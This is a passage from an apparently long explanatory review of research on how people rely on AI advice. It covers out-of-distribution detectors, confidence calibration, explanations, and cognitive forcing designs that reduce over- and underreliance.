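Liu and colleagues therefore also checked how often people agreed with the AI when it was wrong. For pretrial violations, all six groups agreed with wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases, which the researchers took as a sign that people may be better at recognising the AI's mistakes there. But three of the groups couldn't see the predictions during the test, so they can't have been rejecting the AI's advice. Part of the drop must have another cause, such as people and the model judging young defendants by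 different features. Most groups also agreed less often with right predictions on unfamiliar cases.

In the reoffending task, agreement with wrong predictions fell significantly in three groups, only one of which saw the predictions during the test. In the profession task it didn't generally fall. Participants in a pilot study had felt more confident about professions than about defendants. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the AI when a biography was too short for them to feel sure. If so, people may rely on AI most when a case contains little information, whether or not the AI was trained on similar cases. In this task they were right to rely on it, because the AI was still more accurate than they were.

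These results come from simple models and people who don't judge defendants for a living. Liu and colleagues also chose data splits to produce a large drop in the AI's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how large such drops usually are.

It is harder to say what counts as unfamiliar for a language model because its users rarely know what it learned from. Raees and Papangelis note that most research on appropriate reliance uses classification tasks with fixed answers, and that other kinds of AI may require different assumptions. They also call for research on how reliance changes over repeated use. In film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people accepted answers from a chatbot that was nearly always wrong about visual details. Participants may have carried over trust from questions that chatbots answer well, but the experiments included no such questions for comparison.

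### A model that expected dengue

von Felten and colleagues tested the effect of wrong base rates with their three-disease task. They built one model from equal numbers of patients with a cold, influenza and dengue, and another from data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue. The second model was right in 95.0% of its training cases, compared with 82.8% for the balanced model. On a common set of new cases, its accuracy was only 73.2%, against 81.9%. A hospital that compared the training figures would have chosen the worse model.

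The 46 participants, all living in Britain, each diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with each model. They read beforehand that colds were very common, influenza common and dengue very rare. For each model, the researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions, so the advice from the two models was equally accurate, but the errors followed different patterns.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
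|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance | 58% | 75% |

With the dengue-heavy model, participants almost always rejected right advice that contradicted their own answer. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it. But reduced reliance can't fully explain this, because the two ratios add up to 87%, less than the 100% expected if people chose at random which advice to follow. One possible reason is that participants knew dengue was very rare, so it was reasonable to reject a dengue diagnosis even when the experiment counted it as correct.

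The dengue-heavy model still changed what people believed. Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they took some account of its rarity. But they chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers interpret as base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common something is. Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about 21%, while advice from the dengue-heavy model raised them by about 58%. From the same starting odds, the dengue-heavy model's advice would therefore lead to odds about twice as high as the balanced model's.

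Participants working with the dengue-heavy model also became more likely to choose dengue in their first answers, before they saw the advice on that patient. With the balanced model, they became less likely to do so. This makes overreliance harder to measure, because the usual procedure treats the first answer as the person's independent judgement. If earlier advice has already led the person to make the same mistake as the AI, the case drops out of the ratios. The study was small, though, and every participant used both models, so the one they used first could have affected their answers with the second.

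### Warnings about unusual cases

Even people who know that an AI makes mistakes on unusual cases may correct it by the wrong amount. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied people who could adjust an AI's numerical predictions, and expected them to adjust familiar and unusual cases by amounts that were too similar. Suppose the AI's estimates need no correction on familiar cases but are 10 points too low on unusual ones. Someone who adds 5 points every time will be 5 points off on both.

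In the first online experiment, participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unusual cases gave answers that were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than the answers of people who saw only one kind. People could therefore correct the AI fairly well when the size of the correction stayed the same, but struggled to vary it from case to case.

A second experiment added a warning when a case had features outside the normal range or an endorsement when its features were typical. Some people got both messages. The warning reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%. If mixing the two kinds of case caused as much extra error as in the first experiment, people who got both messages would still be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far from the best prediction as people who saw only one kind. In a third experiment,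 the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

These messages helped because they distinguished one case from another, whereas a warning on every answer gives people no reason to treat one answer differently from the next. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes research in which general warnings that an organisation's AI adviser can make things up had weak and mixed effects.

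### How a detector recognises an unfamiliar case

A warning about an unusual case requires a way to identify one. Checking whether a patient's age falls within the range of the training data is easy, but a photo has no single number to check. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested detectors that use the model's internal calculations. One of them works as follows:

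1. The detector runs the training cases through the model and records the internal values that the model computes for each.
2. For each category, such as melanoma, it calculates the average of these values and how much they vary together.
3. It measures how far a new case lies from the nearest category, relative to the normal variation. This is the Mahalanobis distance.
4. Developers set a threshold that 95% of familiar cases stay below. If a new case exceeds it, the system can show a warning or decline to answer.

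For a category with average **μ** and covariance matrix **Σ** (which records how the values vary together), the squared distance of a case with internal values **f** is:

*D*² = (**f** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**f** − **μ**)

For two unrelated values, *D*² is the sum of their squared deviations from their averages, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose the first value averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A case with values of 16 and 60 has *D*² = (6 ÷ 2)² + (10 ÷ 10)² = 10. If both values follow a bell curve, 95% of familiar cases have a *D*² below about 6, so the detector would flag this one.

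A second detector checks whether correlations among the model's internal features fall outside the range found in training. Neither detector requires developers to retrain the model or know in advance what kind of unfamiliar data will appear.

Park and colleagues first showed the need for such checks with a skin lesion model that classified every photo of a face as a vascular lesion, a growth of blood vessels. On other data for the same medical tasks, accuracy fell from 92% to 74% for the skin model, from 82% to 27% for a model that detects Parkinson's disease from movement, and from 78.5% to 2.1% for one that classifies lung sounds.

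### What people do with a detector's score

Park and colleagues then converted the detector's output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 and tested it in an online survey of 192 people without medical training. Participants saw 24 imagined health-screening results based on images, sounds or movement data, half of them with the score. They rated their trust in each result and their willingness to base a medical decision on it. High scores raised trust in the results and low scores lowered it. The score had a moderate effect on trust but only a small one on willingness to act.

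Nobody in the survey made a real decision about their own health, and the researchers didn't measure whether the score led to better decisions. They also didn't assign scores at random, so participants may have distrusted some results because the input itself looked wrong, such as a photo of a car instead of a skin lesion.

The name "confidence score" could also mislead people. The score measures how familiar an input is, and Park and colleagues scaled it so that about 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or more. But the lung sound model was wrong on more than a fifth of familiar recordings. Someone who reads a score of 95 as a 95% chance that the model is right would trust the model too much.

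Harris and colleagues measured whether people correct errors that such a system flags. In each of five rounds, their 130 participants had 18 seconds to check how a model had classified 15 images. The model was wrong on five images per round, and only those had a yellow border, which marked low confidence. For one group, the five images showed cats or dogs, which the model was supposed to recognise, while for the other they showed animals outside its categories, such as squirrels.

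The second group felt they better understood how the model worked and responded faster, but they corrected fewer errors. Judging by the average bonus, participants across both groups finished with about seven wrong classifications over the five rounds, even though the borders marked all 25 of the model's errors. People with little time may therefore leave mistakes uncorrected even when they have a perfect detector.

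### Missed shifts and false alarms

Real detectors miss many unfamiliar cases, especially when the shift is subtle. When set to pass 95% of familiar cases, Park and colleagues' two better detectors flagged at least 95% of the photos of faces and everyday objects. They flagged only 10% and 26% of the images in the other collection of skin lesions, which lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points. They also missed more than half of the new lung recordings, on which the model was almost always wrong, but flagged at least 98% of the new Parkinson's data.

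Detectors can miss images that look normal but come from a different camera or clinic. People need more help with these images than with a photo of a face, which they could easily spot without a detector.

Even a good threshold produces false alarms. If 5% of familiar cases exceed it and only 1% of cases are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 26% of the unfamiliar ones will raise about 50 false alarms and 3 correct ones per 1,000 cases. In the earlier example, suppose the person uses their own judgement (70% accurate) whenever the detector raises an alarm, and follows the AI otherwise:

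| | 10% unfamiliar | 50% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| Detector that catches 26% of unfamiliar cases | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| Detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar cases | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Perfect detector, no false alarms | 88.0% | 80.0% |

The weak detector improves decisions a little when unfamiliar cases are common but makes them slightly worse when such cases are rare, because the person then loses more by overriding good advice after false alarms than they gain from correct alarms. An organisation can't tell whether a detector is worth using without some idea of how often unfamiliar cases will occur.

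People may not recognise false alarms either. In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025) found in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* that readers relied on warning labels on news headlines even when the labels were wrong. They argue that this habit is sensible because most labels people see are correct. If people treat warnings about AI the same way, false alarms will lead them to reject good advice.

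False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. Park and colleagues give the example of a skin model trained only on photos of people with pale skin. Its detector might reject a good photo from someone with darker skin. The rejection would alert developers to a gap in their data, but the patient would get no result until they filled it.

Correctly detecting that a case is unfamiliar doesn't settle whether the AI or a person should decide it. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes a detector that passes unfamiliar cases to a person, although the AI may still be better at some of them. In Liu and colleagues' profession task, a perfect detector that handed every short biography to a person would have lowered accuracy on those biographies from 76.6% to 68.4%.

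## Do confidence scores and explanations help people judge AI advice?

A person who can't tell whether a case is unfamiliar to an AI may still be able to judge the AI's advice by its confidence score or explanation. These can improve decisions only if they differ between right and wrong advice in ways that people notice and act on.

### What a calibrated score means

Confidence calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*:

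*P*(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Of all the answers that such a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Developers measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They group cases with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Expected calibration error = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy − confidence|

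Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 in 60 cases and is right in 48 of them. It gives 0.6 in another 40 cases and is right in 24. Its accuracy is 0.8 in the first group, which is 0.1 below its confidence, and 0.6 in the second, which matches its confidence. Weighting each gap by the group's share of the cases gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. This model is right in 72 of the 100 cases. If it reported a confidence of 0.72 every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to follow. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are less well calibrated but more helpful, because they separate answers that are right 80% of the time from those that are right 60% of the time.

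### When the person and the AI are unsure about the same cases

Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, describes the decision to follow AI advice as a comparison of expected payoffs. If a right decision earns *R* and a wrong one costs *L*, then:

Value of following the AI = *P*(AI is right) × *R* − *P*(AI is wrong) × *L*

The value of deciding alone is calculated the same way, using the person's own chances of being right and wrong. Following the AI is therefore better whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right. A confidence score gives only the AI's chance of being right, so people have to estimate their own.

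Suppose the person in the example gets 70 of the 100 cases right alone. If they are equally accurate in both groups, they get 42 of the 60 high-confidence cases right and 28 of the 40 low-confidence ones. If they follow the AI on the high-confidence cases and their own judgement on the others, they get 48 + 28 = 76 right, more than the person or the AI would alone. But if the person tends to get the same cases wrong as the AI, they might get 46 of the 60 right and 24 of the 40. The same rule then gives 48 + 24 = 72, no better than always following the AI.

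In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of them saw the model's confidence, given as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These scores were well calibrated. Participants who saw them relied on the model more when it was confident, even when they had to choose whether to delegate the decision before seeing its answer. Their decisions did not become more accurate, though with only 36 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Liao reports that people and AI are often uncertain about the same cases, which may explain why accuracy did not improve.

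People may also misread the scores. A confidence of 75% counted as high in one study and medium in another, so two users could easily interpret the same score differently. In a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people sometimes made better decisions when the AI's confidence scores were higher than they should have been, perhaps because people otherwise gave the scores too little weight.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence. This brought some people's confidence closer to their accuracy. It moved other people's confidence further away, mostly by making them overconfident, and they then rejected more of the AI's correct answers, so a score intended to prevent overreliance can cause underreliance.

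### Labels that match the answer and labels that mislead

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study solved only about 26% alone.

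In eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. In seven, the label was misleading, with high confidence for a wrong answer or low confidence for a right one. In the other five, the label was medium confidence.

| | Matching labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
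| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |

Automation bias here compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. For either bias, a value of 1 means the two outcomes were equally common. Misleading labels increased both biases, but underreliance was the larger problem, since people mostly rejected right advice that came with low confidence. The measure of appropriate reliance also includes whether people became more or less confident when they and the AI agreed.

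Participants rated the advice with matching labels as slightly more useful, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label was wrong. Wrong advice was always labelled "high" confidence when the label was misleading and "low" when it matched. The other results could therefore be explained more simply by people trusting advice labelled "high" and distrusting advice labelled "low".

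The matching labels were also more reliable than the confidence scores ordinary calibration provides. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and on those answers the score misleads users just as the misleading labels misled participants. The 20-point gain came from labels that were never misleading, so a real system would probably help less. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading labels may have been harder.

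### Confidence that fits the person's own

A perfectly calibrated confidence score can mislead even someone who reads it correctly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this for yes/no decisions in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that a rational person never becomes less willing to act as their own confidence or the AI's rises, and show that in some situations no decision rule that fits this assumption leads to the best decisions.

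An invented example shows how this can happen. An AI estimates that each of 400 patients has either a 60% or a 70% chance of having a disease. Before seeing the estimate, the doctor either doubts or suspects that the patient is ill. Each combination covers 100 patients:

| | AI estimates 60% | AI estimates 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts it | 55 are ill | 45 are ill |
| Doctor suspects it | 65 are ill | 95 are ill |

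The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 120 of the 200 patients in the first column (60%) and 140 of the 200 in the second (70%) are ill. The doctor's suspicion is informative too. But when the doctor has doubts, a higher estimate from the AI means the patient is less likely to be ill. This could happen if the higher estimates often come from an abnormal blood test, and the doctor knows that a medicine these patients take also makes the test abnormal.

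If treating the ill and not treating the healthy count equally as right decisions, the best policy is to treat everyone except the doubted patients with an estimate of 70%. That gives 55 + 55 + 65 + 95 = 270 right decisions. A doctor who sees only the estimates would find this policy absurd, because it means treating at 60% but not at 70%. If the doctor takes higher estimates as stronger evidence of illness, the most right decisions they can make is 260.

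Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human alignment. The AI's scores are aligned with a person's confidence if the outcome never becomes less likely when one or both rise and neither falls. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. The system would show a doubting doctor 55% instead of 60%, and 45% instead of 70%, and the doctor could then make 270 right decisions by treating everyone above 50%. But the system has to know the doctor's confidence before it can choose a score.

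The first evidence came from existing data on four tasks, including recognising cities in photographs and sarcasm in online comments. People with AI outperformed the AI alone in only one task, the one with the best alignment. The four tasks could differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urged caution.

They then tested this directly with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the four groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. Participants whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15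 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned one.

Those groups had also seen different samples of cards, so the AI's scores may not account for the whole difference. The fourth group provides a cleaner test because it had the same biased samples as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's scores using data from 302 other people. This cut the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but participants made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been the best one and weak when it hadn't. So the theory identifies a real weakness of calibrated scores, but the proposed remedy has produced only a small benefit so far.

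Alignment could also make it easier to learn when to follow an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers someone who finds out the right answer after every decision. If this person has three levels of confidence and the AI has ten possible scores, they may have to learn the best decision separately for each of the 30 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need only three cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. Over *T* decisions, with *H* levels of human confidence and *B* possible AI scores, the loss compared with always deciding optimally can grow in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*). With perfect alignment, it grows no faster than √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), however many scores the AI uses. This result assumes an ideal learner, and real people would probably learn more slowly.

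### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

An explanation might reveal errors that a confidence score can't, because people can see which facts the AI used and whether its reasoning makes sense. Early studies seemed to confirm this, but in most of them the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so people could have improved just by following it more often. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were 51.1% accurate, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

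*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a written argument for a law school answer.

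In all three tasks that Bansal and colleagues tested, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure did not significantly improve decisions either.

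In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI.

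| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which didn't improve accuracy further. By that third stage, participants had already decided once whether to follow the AI, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. But in a second experiment, 100 people saw everything at once, and neither explanations nor probabilities for each possible answer improved accuracy significantly more than the AI's answer alone.

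In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI based its overall verdict on each car's photographs and technical details. Some participants saw only that verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the details, written explanations, or both.

| | Right decisions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
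|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

People made the right decision 63.1% of the time with separate verdicts alone and 63.9% with explanations alone. Those who saw everything followed both right and wrong advice more often. The last two columns would add up to 100% if people followed advice at random. They add up to 111.6% with the verdict alone and 112.8% with everything, so seeing everything hardly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. All four groups did worse than the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI.

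The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed. Participants still followed the overall verdict more often when they could see that the two agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made no clear difference. Outside the experiment, agreement between two sources may well be a sign that an answer is right, so trusting it can be reasonable, but participants could not tell that it was uninformative in this task.

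Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggest that explanations can both increase and reduce overreliance on AI. They asked 200 people to estimate whether cars cost more than $15,000, using AI advice that was right half the time. About half saw which features had influenced each prediction, and they found the AI more transparent. People who found it more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the decision. Both attitudes were associated with giving up more right answers to follow wrong advice. But among people with similar trust and similar views on responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers.

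These links come mostly from questionnaires that participants filled in after the task, so they don't show what caused what. People who had often followed the AI may have described it as competent to justify their choices. The explanations themselves were only weakly correlated with giving up right answers (0.105), and a correlation that small could be due to chance in a group of this size.

### Evidence without a verdict

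If explanations persuade people mainly by supporting the AI's conclusion, showing them the evidence without the conclusion may help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people who rated whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

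A fact-checking AI was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rating. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The confidence score was useful because it determined whether the AI or people decided, and nobody had to interpret it.

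Jain and colleagues then gave different groups different parts of the AI's output and compared their accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Raters who saw only the verdict and a confidence score also relied too much on the AI.

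Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% for people without help. Good advice helped them less than it helped raters who saw the AI's verdict, but bad advice did not detectably lower their accuracy. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when their majority votes were used for the hard sentences. That required several people to check each sentence, which few workplaces could do for ordinary decisions.

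The quotations may have helped partly because they were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jain and colleagues classified advice as wrong when the AI's verdict was wrong, but these raters never saw the verdict. So the result doesn't show that people can recognise bad evidence.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each considered eight claims and chose whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and confidence, and could click to open two documents of evidence on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

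Participants relied on the AI's verdicts 73.4% of the time when they were right and 35.7% of the time when they were wrong, a much wider gap than in the used-car experiment. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Among participants who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Some people apparently read the explanation instead of the documents.

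Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. It does suggest that people check sources more often when checking is convenient. In earlier studies, people opened links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time, while 64% of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

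### When checking costs less than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers an account that fits most of these results. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will accept the AI's answer without doing either. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes the answer easier to check.

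Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a careful check catches 80% of its errors, and catching one saves 20 minutes of later work. A check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes of later work, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Comparing the answer with a quoted passage for one minute makes sense, but redoing the task for ten minutes does not. Nor does spending three minutes studying a list of the features that influenced the answer, even if the list would expose as many errors as the quotation.

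The benefit of a check also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its errors do. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the same check is worth about 20 seconds. A hospital might still want its doctors to make that check, because an error could harm a patient far more than it harms the doctor who missed it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for a single decision, it matters more whether people can use an explanation to verify the answer than whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached the answer. For example, a quotation from a contract can settle a question about a deadline even if the model found the answer in some other way. A complete account of the model's calculations would be faithful but could take far too long to check. Faithful explanations can still help people learn over time where a model fails.

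Cohen and colleagues found the clearest benefit from explanations in a third experiment. They gave 80 people law school admission questions, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right 60% of the time. The researchers divided participants into four groups of 20:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right decisions | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
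| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who read the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they got better at telling the two apart. They were also the only group to outperform the AI. These results contradict a general conclusion from Bansal and colleagues' study that explanations only make advice more persuasive.

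The effort of checking may explain the difference between the law questions and the visual puzzles. Each law question contains a short text, so a reader can check every step of a written argument against it. To check a description of a visual pattern, people may have to work out the pattern again. But Cohen and colleagues didn't measure effort. The content of an explanation must also matter, because the expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study helped much less with the same law questions. Even with the best explanations, participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

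The value of an explanation also changes as people improve. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after the raters had practised and their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer clearly helped with the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full output alongside its verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. An organisation that tests an explanation only on new staff could therefore keep using it after it starts making them less accurate.

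People can still be misled when AI advice is easy to check, because the AI usually selects what they check. A genuine quotation can come from an unreliable website or leave out the next sentence, which contradicts it.

Other advice can't be checked when people need it. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. An explanation might list the defendant's age and previous arrests, but the judge would still have to decide how much each matters, which is most of the original task. For predictions like this, a calibrated confidence score at least shows how often similar predictions have been right.

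## Does making people think for themselves first help?

Even a good explanation does nothing for someone who accepts the AI's answer without reading it. Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who know enough to get a diagnosis right but might reason carelessly. AI systems can use it in three main forms:

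- With a required first answer, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. If the two differ, they may want to know why.
- With a delay, the advice appears only after a wait. People may form a guess in the meantime and check the advice against it.
- With advice on request, people see the AI's answer only if they ask for it. They may study it more closely because they chose to see it.

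Many participants in the experiments described earlier overrelied on AI even though they had already answered on their own. Requiring people to answer first therefore doesn't prevent overreliance, but it might reduce it.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no better decisions

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three forms with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

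Each participant worked under two of six conditions, chosen at random. One of the six offered no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three each had a forcing feature, which made people give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or press a button before they saw the advice. The table gives the share of meals for which people removed the right ingredient. The last column is calculated from the other two.

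| | AI wrong | All meals | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% | 40% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 56% | 72% |
| Advice with forcing | 27% | 57% | 67% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately were 41 percentage points less accurate than people without AI. Making people think for themselves first reduced that gap to 22 points. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they seem to have lost about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right, and there were three times as many of those.

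Whether forcing improves decisions therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people respond as they did here, with accuracy rising 19 points when the AI is wrong and falling 5 points when it is right, forcing raises overall accuracy when the AI errs in more than about 21% of cases. With an AI that errs in 5% of cases, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. These estimates are rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and people might treat a more accurate AI differently.

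### Who benefits, and what they are asked to think about

Buçinca and colleagues report that participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Forcing also helped people more, on average, if they scored high on Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how motivated people are to do demanding mental work. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that most people would rather avoid such work across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

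Forcing people to think for themselves may therefore be least helpful to those who need it most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing features failed to reduce the bias introduced by AI recommendations, particularly among participants with a low Need for Cognition.

A delay gives people time to think but nothing specific to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions instead. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a draft and a plan of the steps behind it. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions in the plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

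The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Adding the what-if questions to them didn't seem to help further and may have done harm, but participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. This result and the low ratings in the meal experiment suggest that an organisation shouldn't choose a forcing feature by asking users which one they like.

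### Arguing against the AI when people trust it too much

If forcing also makes people reject good advice, it might work better when used selectively. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied an AI's behaviour according to how much each person trusted it at that moment. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictitious patients. Participants answered each of 30 problems before and after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

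These trust ratings predicted how people treated the next piece of advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

In one experiment, the AI added a short argument for its answer whenever a participant's trust was below 5. In another, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. The researchers compared each version with an AI that never adapted. They measured total inappropriate reliance as the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates.

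| Trust | What the AI added | Drop in total inappropriate reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Supporting argument | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Counter-argument | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The ranges cover science questions with a well-calibrated AI, the same questions with an overconfident AI, and the diagnoses. Srinivasan and Thomason's headline results come from two different interventions. Supporting arguments at low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%, and counter-arguments at high trust improved accuracy by up to 20%. Both figures apply only to problems where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's and trust was low or high. Across all disagreements, the gains were generally smaller.

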